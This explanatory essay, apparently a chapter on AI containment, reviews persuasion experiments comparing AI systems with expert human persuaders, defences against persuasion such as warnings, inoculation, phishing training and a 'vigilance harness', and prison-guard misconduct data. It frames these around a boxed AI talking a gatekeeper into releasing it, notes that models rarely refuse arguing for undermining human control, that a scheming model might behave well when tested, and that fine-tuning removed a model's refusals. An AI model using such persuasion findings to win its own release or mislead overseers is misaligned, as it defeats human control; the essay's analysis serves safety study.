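In short text conversations, current AI systems change people's political opinions more than skilled human persuaders do. Researchers have shown this in controlled experiments with thousands of people, which are much firmer evidence than the AI-box games. But the participants were paid survey respondents who had not been asked to guard anything.

Most of these experiments report a percentage-point shift, which is the change in average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. If people who discuss a policy with an AI average 60 afterwards, and similar people who discuss something else average 50, the shift is 10 points.

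### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing how well AI systems and people persuade. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, and the researchers registered their plans for each experiment before collecting the data. Each participant exchanged text messages with either a person or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten positions on British policy, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

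The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13.9 points. Debaters who had competed at world championships shifted it by 8.3, although they had researched the issues in advance, practised with real participants and could win £1,000 bonuses. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. Coached debaters reached 9.7 points. The researchers put the AI's lead at 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after, which differs slightly from subtracting the figures above because each estimate compares people within one experiment. They also estimated how much individual persuaders differed, and found nobody who did better than the AI.

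Debaters learn to impress judges, so they may not be the best at persuading strangers. The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. They received the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour. They shifted opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI shifted it by 5.9 points more than they did.

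The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. People who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, while those who talked with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave larger amounts.

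The chat platform put the humans at some disadvantage because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. Canvassers might do better in person, but a text-only contest is the relevant test for a boxed AI.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. To find out whether this explained the difference in persuasiveness, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that produced text at the same rate as a person.

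Delaying the replies was easy, but the models didn't reliably obey instructions about length. The researchers therefore set a new target each day to bring the overall average into line:

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here ℓ is the length to ask for, E is the debaters' average, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If the debaters average 51 words and the AI has averaged 55 over the first half of the conversations, the target for the second half is (51 − 27.5)/0.5, or 47 words.

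The constrained AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message. It shifted opinion by 4.2 points less than the unconstrained AI and by about the same amount as the coached debaters. Because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the two versions, the limits must have caused the drop.

The researchers think the AI benefits from fitting more factual claims into a conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims, and the constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinion moved. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. With the constrained AI, participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much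 as their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was or how well their partner understood them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from earlier experiments, in which 19 language models talked with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average shift in participants' views from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. At that rate, going from 12 claims to 37 would add 7.5 points, well above the 4.2 that the 2026 experiment found. The two teams counted claims differently, but each extra claim probably adds less than the one before.

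The explanation based on claims is less secure than the finding about throughput, because the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, and the strong correlation comes from only 13 averages. It is also unclear why making more claims would help. A longer list may be more likely to include something that suits the reader. If so, a faster AI is also searching faster for the argument that works on a particular gatekeeper. Readers may instead take a long list as a sign of a strong case, and a gatekeeper could perhaps learn to ignore the length.

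Builders could use the throughput result, because they control how fast a confined AI can communicate. Limiting the AI to human speed and length removed about 30% of its effect. The remaining effect was still as large as that of a coached champion debater, and human players with no record as champion debaters have persuaded gatekeepers to release them in the AI-box game. A much tighter limit might do more. Cutting the number of claims from 37 to 12 reduced the effect by about 2.6 points for each halving, and if that trend continued, a conversation with a single claim would barely change opinion. Nobody has tested this, and the extrapolation doesn't account for how much one claim can matter when it answers an important question from the gatekeeper.

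### False claims that readers don't notice

Participants in the 2026 experiments were very poor at noticing when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with changes of opinion.

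A gatekeeper therefore can't rely on feeling lied to as a warning. Checking each claim would be safer, but 37 claims in 14 minutes leaves about 23 seconds per claim, even if the gatekeeper spends no time reading or replying. A slower channel would allow more time for checking, even if it didn't make the AI less convincing.

In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate information. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

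The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. In a separate test, the researchers told a model to invent information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may simply result from making many claims quickly. If so, training an AI to be accurate wouldn't necessarily make it less persuasive, and an AI that never lied could still persuade a gatekeeper.

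### What remains after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the same policies. For most of them, about ten months had passed. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

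Most of the change had disappeared months later, but the small effect that remained is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, so at least some people had really changed their minds.

The fading of persuasion over time gives a gatekeeper little protection by itself, because releasing the AI takes only a moment. SoundLogic changed his mind again only after he had lost his AI-box game. Waiting overnight to decide may not be enough either, because 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month in the 2025 experiments. None of these studies measured how much of the effect remains after one night.

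A gatekeeper would also talk with the AI more than once. Hackenburg and colleagues note that repeated conversations might sustain or increase the persuasive effect, but that researchers have not yet tested this.

### Why other studies found a smaller advantage

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.09.

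Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, and the models they covered range from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, all weaker than those in the 2026 experiments. Seven of their twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, which probably hides much of an AI's ability to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, talking with an AI shifted opinion 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. Hölbling and colleagues also found that AI did worse with single messages once they adjusted for the model and the subject, but they warn that twelve results are too few for a reliable analysis of this kind.

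The results they averaged also vary widely. They attribute about three-quarters of that variation to real differences between the studies and the rest to chance. This suggests that the average is zero because AI is more persuasive than humans in some settings and less persuasive in others, rather than because the two are equally persuasive everywhere.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 Americans texts on ten political issues. Single messages from GPT-4, an older model, changed opinions no more than neutral texts did.

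GPT-4 did better in live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate either GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes. Some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, its odds of moving the participant towards its side were 81.2% higher than those of a human opponent without them. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two in 64.4% (1.812/2.812) of the cases in which they weren't equally persuasive. Without the facts, its odds were 21.9% higher, but the confidence interval ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher, so the result doesn't show a difference.

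GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and the human participants wrote more. This limit could explain why GPT-4 merely matched its human opponents when it had no personal facts to use, since later systems lost about 30% of their effect when they had to write short, slow messages.

The debates first seemed to show that the personal facts made GPT-4 more persuasive, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected P value for the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them was 0.07 instead of 0.04, so the difference was not statistically significant. The much larger 2025 experiments tried several ways of tailoring the conversation to the participant, and these added only 0.43 points on average.

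Chalmers advised researchers to keep knowledge about human beings from a contained AI. This evidence suggests that hiding a gatekeeper's age and politics from the AI would achieve very little. But the experiments used brief conversations and profiles with little detail, and an AI that talked with the same gatekeeper every day would learn much more about that person.

The most recent models have also been more persuasive than political advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and two issues, immigration and the minimum wage. Claude models were generally the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Conversations with the AI raised support for a pro-immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds,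 while the conversations typically ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the AI. Outperforming an advertisement is also a lower bar than outperforming a skilled person in conversation.

| Study | AI persuaders | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Six models, with long and fast messages | Champion debaters and canvassers | AI ahead by about 4 to 6 points |
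| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4, one or two sentences at a time | Other participants | AI ahead only when it had personal facts |
| Hölbling and colleagues | GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, mostly single messages | Human persuaders in seven studies | No overall difference |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | GPT-4, single texts | Neutral texts | No difference |
| Chen and colleagues | Seven models from 2025, in conversation | Short campaign videos | AI ahead |

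Differences in the model, the format and the opponent explain most of the disagreement between studies. Newer models in free conversation are more persuasive than people, while older models that could write only a little are about as persuasive. Schoenegger and colleagues, whose study is one of the seven in the meta-analysis, had already found an AI to be more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade.

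The remaining disagreement is about whether facts are what persuades people. Chen and colleagues instructed models to rely on information, the same instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments. This made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. They also rated each conversation for its use of sources, evidence and numbers, and found almost no link between that rating and how far people's views moved.

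These results make it less likely that adding facts always makes an AI more persuasive. A gatekeeper who prepared only for an AI that uses many facts would be assuming that it has only one way to persuade them. The results don't directly contradict the correlation between persuasiveness and the number of claims, because rating how prominent the evidence is differs from counting claims. The instruction may also have changed other things about how GPT-5 argued.

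### People who start out opposed

A gatekeeper starts with a firm view that the AI should stay contained, so evidence about people with strong opinions is more relevant than averages across all participants.

In Salvi and colleagues' debates, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal facts was no longer statistically significant on the topics people felt most strongly about. This is weak evidence of resistance because the estimate was still 64% higher odds, and it came from only a third of the debates and had a very wide margin of error.

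In other experiments, from 2025, the average conversation shifted opinion by 9.4 points overall and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Part of the difference arises because someone at 10 on a 100-point scale has more room to move up than someone at 70. Still, initial disagreement didn't prevent people from changing their opinions.

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues assigned each AI to argue against the position the participant had stated beforehand. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 argued for a policy that people had opposed, the share who ended up supporting it was about 26 percentage points higher than in the control group. Changing sides is closer to a gatekeeper's decision than moving along a scale, although the participants gave up nothing by doing so.

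In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the change lasted at least two months. Conspiracy theorists are often thought to be nearly immune to argument. The facts supported the AI's arguments in that study, but they wouldn't support a dangerous AI's arguments for its release. However, Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

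A strong belief is therefore not enough to protect someone from an AI's arguments. But these studies don't test whether a resolution would protect them. A person who believes in a conspiracy theory hasn't usually promised anyone to keep believing it, whereas a gatekeeper may have decided to refuse even if they come to think the AI is safe.

### Ability and willingness

All these AI systems tried to persuade people because researchers told them to. An AI might be able to persuade a gatekeeper but never try to, so showing that it would try requires separate evidence.

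*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models tried to persuade when asked to argue for positions ranging from harmless to extremely dangerous. The study, conducted for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, did not measure whether anyone would have been convinced.

On clearly harmful topics, such as violence and human trafficking, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, though the rate depended on its settings. It attempted about 90% of the requests when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length.

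The topic closest to containment was undermining human control. Even the two more cautious models refused requests about this or about conspiracy theories only 15% to 20% of the time. Earlier models had hardly ever refused.

A refusal in this test means that a model declined to help a user, which is weak evidence about whether a model with goals of its own would argue for its own release. A model that wanted to get out would also have a reason to behave well when it suspected a test. A model that argues for anything on request may have no interest in getting out.

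Further training can also stop a model from refusing requests for persuasive text. Dalmiere and colleagues began with a small model that other developers had already altered to refuse less often. It still refused some instructions to make a text more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy texts until it complied. Further training on persuasive arguments then made it better at the task.

Today's systems may well not try to talk their way past their supervisors mainly because they are unwilling to. But that unwillingness can't justify relying on a gatekeeper, because the gatekeeper wouldn't need to resist persuasion if builders could count on an AI never to attempt it.

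### From an average shift to a single decision

Containment fails if one person takes a single action, but the experiments measured how far people moved on a scale on average. The same average shift can occur whether many people would act or very few.

Suppose 100 gatekeepers each rate their willingness to release the AI at 5 out of 100, and each would release it only at 90 or above. If a conversation moves all of them to 15, the average shift is 10 points and nobody releases the AI. If it moves 11 of them to 96 and leaves the other 89 at 5, the average shift is still about 10 points, but 11 gatekeepers release the AI.

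Even a uniform shift in willingness can make a rare failure much more common. Suppose gatekeepers' willingness to release the AI follows a bell curve, and only those at least four standard deviations above the average would release it. That is about one gatekeeper in 31,600. If the AI makes everyone more willing by half a standard deviation, the figure rises to about one in 4,300, roughly seven times as many. If the release point is only two standard deviations above the average, the same shift roughly triples the share, from 2.3% to 6.7%. These numbers depend on the shape of the curve far from its centre, where none of the experiments collected data about gatekeepers.

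Gatekeepers may well be harder to persuade than the published shifts suggest. Participants lost nothing by changing their answer, and most had probably never thought hard about the policy. A gatekeeper knows that the AI may try to persuade them, has a duty to refuse and expects terrible consequences if they are wrong. They can also change their opinion without acting on it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which conversations packed with information were less effective at producing political action.

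The donation experiment only partly answers this objection. Giving away some of a £1 bonus is a real action, but it costs little and most people approve of it. Nobody had told the participants to keep the money no matter what.

The experiments could also make gatekeepers look more resistant to persuasion than they are. Conversations lasted minutes, and participants could leave after the second turn, whereas a gatekeeper might spend hours with the same AI every day. The AI systems argued for a policy or charity that the researchers had chosen, and they had nothing to offer participants in return, whereas a boxed AI could be useful to the gatekeeper. The AI that people worry about would also be far more capable than any of these models. The average effect would be a poor guide if a small minority of people were very easy to persuade and one of them were on duty.

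We can't tell which set of errors is larger, so the shift of 13.9 points can't reliably be converted into a probability of release. The comparison between humans and machines probably carries over to a gatekeeper better than the size of the shift does. Defenders of the AI-box game used to have to imagine a machine more persuasive than its human players. Existing systems are now more persuasive than champion debaters in one kind of text conversation, though it is shorter and less personal than the game.

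Experiments of this size could measure rare failures if researchers gave people a rule to keep, offered them a serious reward for keeping it, and told the AI to talk them out of it. In the first two of the 2026 experiments, participants had 6,489 conversations with the unconstrained AI. If nobody gave in over that many independent conversations, the researchers could be 95% confident that the failure rate for that AI and that kind of person was below about 0.05%. As in the AI-box game, though, the danger wouldn't be real.

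## Experiments on helping people resist persuasion

Warnings and training make people somewhat harder to persuade, but researchers have found nothing that makes them immune. The most effective measures cut the average shift in opinion by about half. A gatekeeper would probably benefit less, because anyone who takes the job already knows that the AI may argue for its release.

### Paying people to be right

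In the experiments on political opinion, participants lost nothing by changing their minds. Schoenegger and colleagues instead paid people for correct answers on a quiz. The latest version of their study is *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025).

In the main experiment, 888 people each answered ten two-choice questions. Of these, 180 worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that the persuader's input "may or may not be helpful", but not which answer the persuader had to support.

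| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right one | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and lowered it more when it argued for the wrong one. Its misleading arguments reduced accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, so about one in five answers that would otherwise have been right were wrong. Averaged over both kinds of question, Claude's partners got about 69% right, so they would have done at least as well by ignoring its arguments.

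A reward for being right therefore doesn't stop people from being misled. The study can't show whether the reward helps, because all the quiz takers had the same incentive. Money may also do little for someone who wants to answer correctly but can't tell which answer is right, and a gatekeeper judging whether an AI is safe could easily be in that position.

Quiz takers became harder for the AI models to persuade as the quiz went on. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed people. This lead shrank by about one point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. In a second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, the lead started at about 7 points and had disappeared by the end. Human persuaders were equally effective throughout.

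The decline came mainly from questions on which the AI argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had remained at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, the rate at which they followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People seem to have caught the AI arguing for something false and trusted it less afterward, although Liu and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

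This is encouraging for a gatekeeper who talks with the same AI every day. But quiz takers could catch the AI only when they were already confident of the answer, and it was randomly assigned to mislead them about half the time. A boxed AI could choose when to mislead, and its gatekeeper couldn't check many of its claims.

### Labels and warnings

A simpler measure is to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to do this since 2 August 2026.

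Labeling a message as AI-written doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinion by 9.7 points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, but the label made no detectable difference to how much their opinions shifted. The confidence interval for its effect, compared with no label, ran from 1.7 points less persuasion to 2.0 points more.

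Some other studies have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the arguments were labeled as coming from an AI. But how persuasive readers think a text is can differ from how much it persuades them, and Gallegos and colleagues measured the latter.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim.

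People learned almost nothing new from the label, because at least 98% of participants in every group recognised that they were talking with an AI. A gatekeeper knows that too. The instructions did disclose something new, the chatbot's purpose. People who read them argued back more and wrote slightly more messages, so the disclosure didn't work by making them leave early.

A more general warning can have a similar effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a short text saying that language models can present information selectively and may have been instructed to persuade. The text reduced the change in participants' political views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the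 AI would take gave no detectable extra protection.

The work has not yet gone through peer review, and the warning reduced the shift in opinion by only about 2 points on the 100-point scale, because opinions hadn't moved far even without it. Still, the result suggests that a warning can help people who don't know exactly what a persuader will argue. The warning is a broad defence, and in the earlier fifty-approach example a broad defence was far more useful than blocking one trick.

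Gatekeepers have, in effect, already had this warning. The shifts measured in people who didn't know the AI's purpose may therefore be about twice as large as a gatekeeper's would be, but builders can't expect another warning to halve the risk again. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that people may respond less to a disclosure once they are used to it, and a gatekeeper who sees the same notice every time they start work could easily get used to it.

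The researchers' disclosure was accurate because they had written the chatbot's instructions. The builders of a boxed AI may not know its goals, in which case they can warn the gatekeeper only that it might be dangerous.

### Practising beforehand

Inoculation lets people practise against weakened versions of an argument before they meet the full one. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which applies the idea to teaching people about AI, explains that inoculation works by making people realise that their position is open to attack and by having them work out counterarguments in advance. It cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that found robust effects in many settings, including "umbrella protection" against arguments that the practice hadn't covered.

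Umbrella protection is good news for a gatekeeper who can't list every trick. If practice against ten arguments also helps against an eleventh, learning about known tricks is more useful than the fifty-approach example suggests, because in that example blocking one approach had no effect on the others. But the meta-analysis is older than conversational AI. It's also easier to resist an argument that happens to be new than one that a persuader has selected because the practice doesn't help against it.

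Builders who wanted to inoculate a gatekeeper against persuasion would need realistic arguments for releasing an AI. AI-box games that ended in release would be an obvious source, but the players have mostly kept the transcripts secret.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a different kind of preparation, a game called LLMimic in which people play a language model during its training. Players predict the next word in a text, imitate sample answers and learn to choose the responses that score best. The researchers randomly assigned 274 people in the United States to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without a specific cause, or recommended a particular hotel.

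The odds that the chatbot would succeed were 42% lower among people who had played the game than among those who had watched the video. If it had persuaded half of the video group, it would have persuaded about 37% of the players. The evidence is weak, because the result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045) and the confidence interval ran from 1% to 66% lower odds. The chatbot also succeeded less often when it asked for money for charity, so part of the game's effect may have been to make people warier of every request. Players who did donate to charity gave more on average than donors in the video group.

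### Training people at work

People may be more alert in a short experiment than during an ordinary working day. Anti-phishing training gives some idea of how well employees stay on guard, because they, like a gatekeeper, have to remain careful through long periods in which nothing goes wrong. But an employee who clicks a harmful link in a phishing email has been tricked into it, while a persuaded gatekeeper knowingly chooses the outcome.

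Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. In eight monthly campaigns in 2023, it sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page, or an error message if they were in the control group. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Employees who had recently completed their compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

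The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Employees clicked on the least effective email 1.8% of the time and on the most effective one 30.8% of the time. Training would have barely hindered an attacker who had discovered the most effective email, which fooled 31.0% of the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% of each trained group.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of the people who received training formally completed it. Those who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues couldn't tell whether the lessons had helped or whether more careful people were more likely to finish them. Builders could require a gatekeeper to complete the training, so the trial doesn't show that thorough training would fail.

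About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. A single test would have missed many of the people who eventually clicked.

An earlier trial at a company was even less encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training people after they clicked did not make them more resistant and could even make them more susceptible. A later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), examined which components of such training matter. According to Ho and colleagues, it found small improvements, but employees did just as well if they received only emails warning them of the consequences of failing again. Most of the benefit may therefore come from being reminded of the danger, which would fit the experiments on warnings.

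If training adds so little, builders might do better to choose people who are naturally resistant. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Hydari and colleagues attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences between people, but estimate that the earlier click itself may account for 1.4 to 7.1 of the 11 percentage points between the two groups.

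But selecting people based on one test wouldn't achieve much. The overall click rate was 12.5%, and keeping only the people who had passed the previous test would have lowered it by about three points. Practice can also make people more vulnerable. Employees who engaged with the training page were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it, perhaps because their mistake had no consequences. Mistakes made while practising with the AI-box game are also harmless, so they might affect a gatekeeper in the same way.

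### Using a language model as the gatekeeper

A language model doesn't get bored or tired, so builders might want one to act as the gatekeeper or advise a human gatekeeper. However, language models can also be persuaded.

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) studied vigilance, the ability to use good advice and reject bad advice. They gave six recent models tasks such as finding a genuine bargain among online listings that included a scam. Another model, GPT-5, offered advice. Without advice, each model solved 67% to 74% of the tasks on average. Bad advice lowered the success rate by 41 percentage points, and good advice raised it by 20.

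Models that did well on a task when working alone weren't reliably better at resisting bad advice about it. Across 18 combinations of model and type of task, the correlation was 0.28, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Task skill and vigilance therefore appear to be separate capacities. Persuasiveness is also distinct, since a model could write convincing advice without being good at spotting bad advice. But GPT-5 was the only adviser, so the results can't show whether more persuasive models are also more vigilant. Builders would have to test a machine gatekeeper's vigilance directly instead of inferring it from its other abilities.

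The models followed bad advice even though they could recognise it. When the researchers asked them to rate the recommended actions from −1 to 1, they gave bad ones −0.47 on average and good ones 0.54. This suggested a way to protect the models that Robinson and colleagues call a "vigilance harness".

The harness sends the model three separate queries. One extracts the action that the adviser recommends. Another asks the model to rate that action without showing it the adviser's message, and the third asks what the model would do on its own. A formula then updates the harness's trust in the adviser, on a scale from 0 to 1. If trust starts at 0.5 and the model gives the action a rating of v, trust after the first piece of advice is:

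0.5 + 0.25 × v × |v|

When the adviser and the model disagree, the harness follows the adviser only if this number is higher than the model's estimated success rate when working alone. A model that solves 70% of tasks alone would therefore accept the first piece of advice only if it rated the action above about 0.89.

The harness raised success rates by 36 points when the advice was bad, recovering most of the loss. A simple reminder that the advice might be manipulative raised them by 18. But the harness also lowered success rates by 17 points when the advice was good, cancelling most of the 20 points that good advice had added. Robinson and colleagues write that it largely retains the benefits of good advice, but these averages suggest otherwise. Much of its protection seems to have come from ignoring the adviser, in the same way that a human gatekeeper can stay safe by refusing everything.

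The harness also needs a model that can judge the proposed action without help. A model can often recognise a scam from the listing, but to judge a proposal to release an AI, it would have to determine whether that AI was safe. A machine gatekeeper may be no better at this than a human one.

Builders could give the gatekeeper a second AI as an adviser and leave the decision to the person. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with 320 people. Participants judged whether a student had passed a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount, after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw a written explanation of it. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and didn't make their decisions more accurate. An adviser that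 argues its case might therefore just be another AI that the gatekeeper has to resist.

### Persuaders who adapt to the defence

Most of the AI persuaders in these experiments could respond to the person or model they were trying to influence, but none of the experiments tested whether a persuader could learn to overcome the protective measure.

| Measure | What the persuader could do | Tested against a persuader who adapted to the measure? |
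|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | Reply during a live chat | No, and chance decided when it had to mislead |
| AI label on a written message | Nothing, because the message was fixed | No |
| Disclosure of the chatbot's instructions | Reply during a live chat | No, the chatbot's server had no information about who saw them |
| General warning | Reply during a live chat | No |
| Inoculation | Use arguments that the practice hadn't covered | Not against an AI that searched for gaps |
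| LLMimic | Reply and personalise its messages | No |
| Anti-phishing training | Nothing, because the emails were fixed in advance | No |
| Vigilance harness | Write new advice as the task progressed | No |

The missing test matters because a persuader that knew about a warning could avoid the arguments that warned people expect from a chatbot. The effect might be large. In the hospital trial, training lowered the click rate by 1.7 points, while the gap between the least and most effective emails was 29 points, so an attacker could gain far more by choosing a better email than the hospital gained by training its staff.

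To run this test, researchers could let an AI practise on people who had received a warning, show it which conversations had succeeded, and then compare its effect on new groups of warned and unwarned people. Hackenburg and colleagues gave human debaters similar practice, and it made them somewhat more persuasive. If practice let the AI persuade warned people as much as unwarned ones, the warning would have protected people only from a persuader that wasn't prepared for it.

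## Real gatekeepers under pressure

Prison officers, software maintainers and help-desk workers, unlike volunteers in games and experiments, guard things that matter, and some of the people they deal with want to get past them. Their record shows how gatekeepers behave when the danger is real, although until recently all the persuaders were human.

### Prison guards and clever prisoners

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, the forum post that recommended prison guards as gatekeepers, includes a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky is in prison. The writer very much doubts that Yudkowsky could get a real guard to release him within a few hours, despite his wins in the AI-box game. Guards don't seem to release prisoners very often, even those more intelligent than they are.

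A commenter replied that most prisoners have little to offer a guard or threaten one with. A guard who lets a prisoner go will almost certainly suffer for it, and the prisoner, who must then spend a lifetime in hiding, can't easily return the favour. A boxed AI might have far more to offer.

Prisons also don't depend on one guard's refusal. A guard who wanted to free a prisoner would have to get him past locked doors, head counts, searches and other guards. Such releases are rare, which is good evidence that the whole arrangement works but weak evidence about how easily a prisoner can win over one guard. Smaller kinds of corruption are better evidence about that, because a guard can commit them alone.

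The Ministry of Justice's *Prison Officers* (2026), a written answer to a parliamentary question, gives figures for officers in England and Wales accused of an inappropriate relationship with a prisoner or former prisoner.

| Year to 31 March | Officers investigated | Officers penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40 | 12 |
| 2021 | 45 | 11 |
| 2022 | 28 | 14 |
| 2023 | 39 | 17 |
| 2024 | 40 | 19 |
| 2025 | 42 | 23 |

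If there are roughly 20,000 officers at these grades, 23 penalties amount to a little over one per thousand officers in a year. This gives the objection some support, since officers spend whole working days among prisoners and nearly all of them receive no such penalty. Relationships with prisoners are also a small part of staff misconduct. Inside Time's *More prison staff appear in court as 1,000 staff have been disciplined* reports that 939 prison and probation staff were penalised in the same year for offences of all kinds.

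But the table leaves out some of the worst cases. When a court convicts an officer, the service dismisses them without recording the type of misconduct in this data. The Ministry of Justice's *Prison Officers* answer of 1 April 2026 gives the number of prisoners involved in proven cases that led to a staff member's conviction for misconduct in public office. There were none in 2020 and 22 in 2025. The ministry said it was catching more of the staff who break the rules. If better detection explains the rise, the earlier figures missed many cases, and the latest ones probably miss some too.

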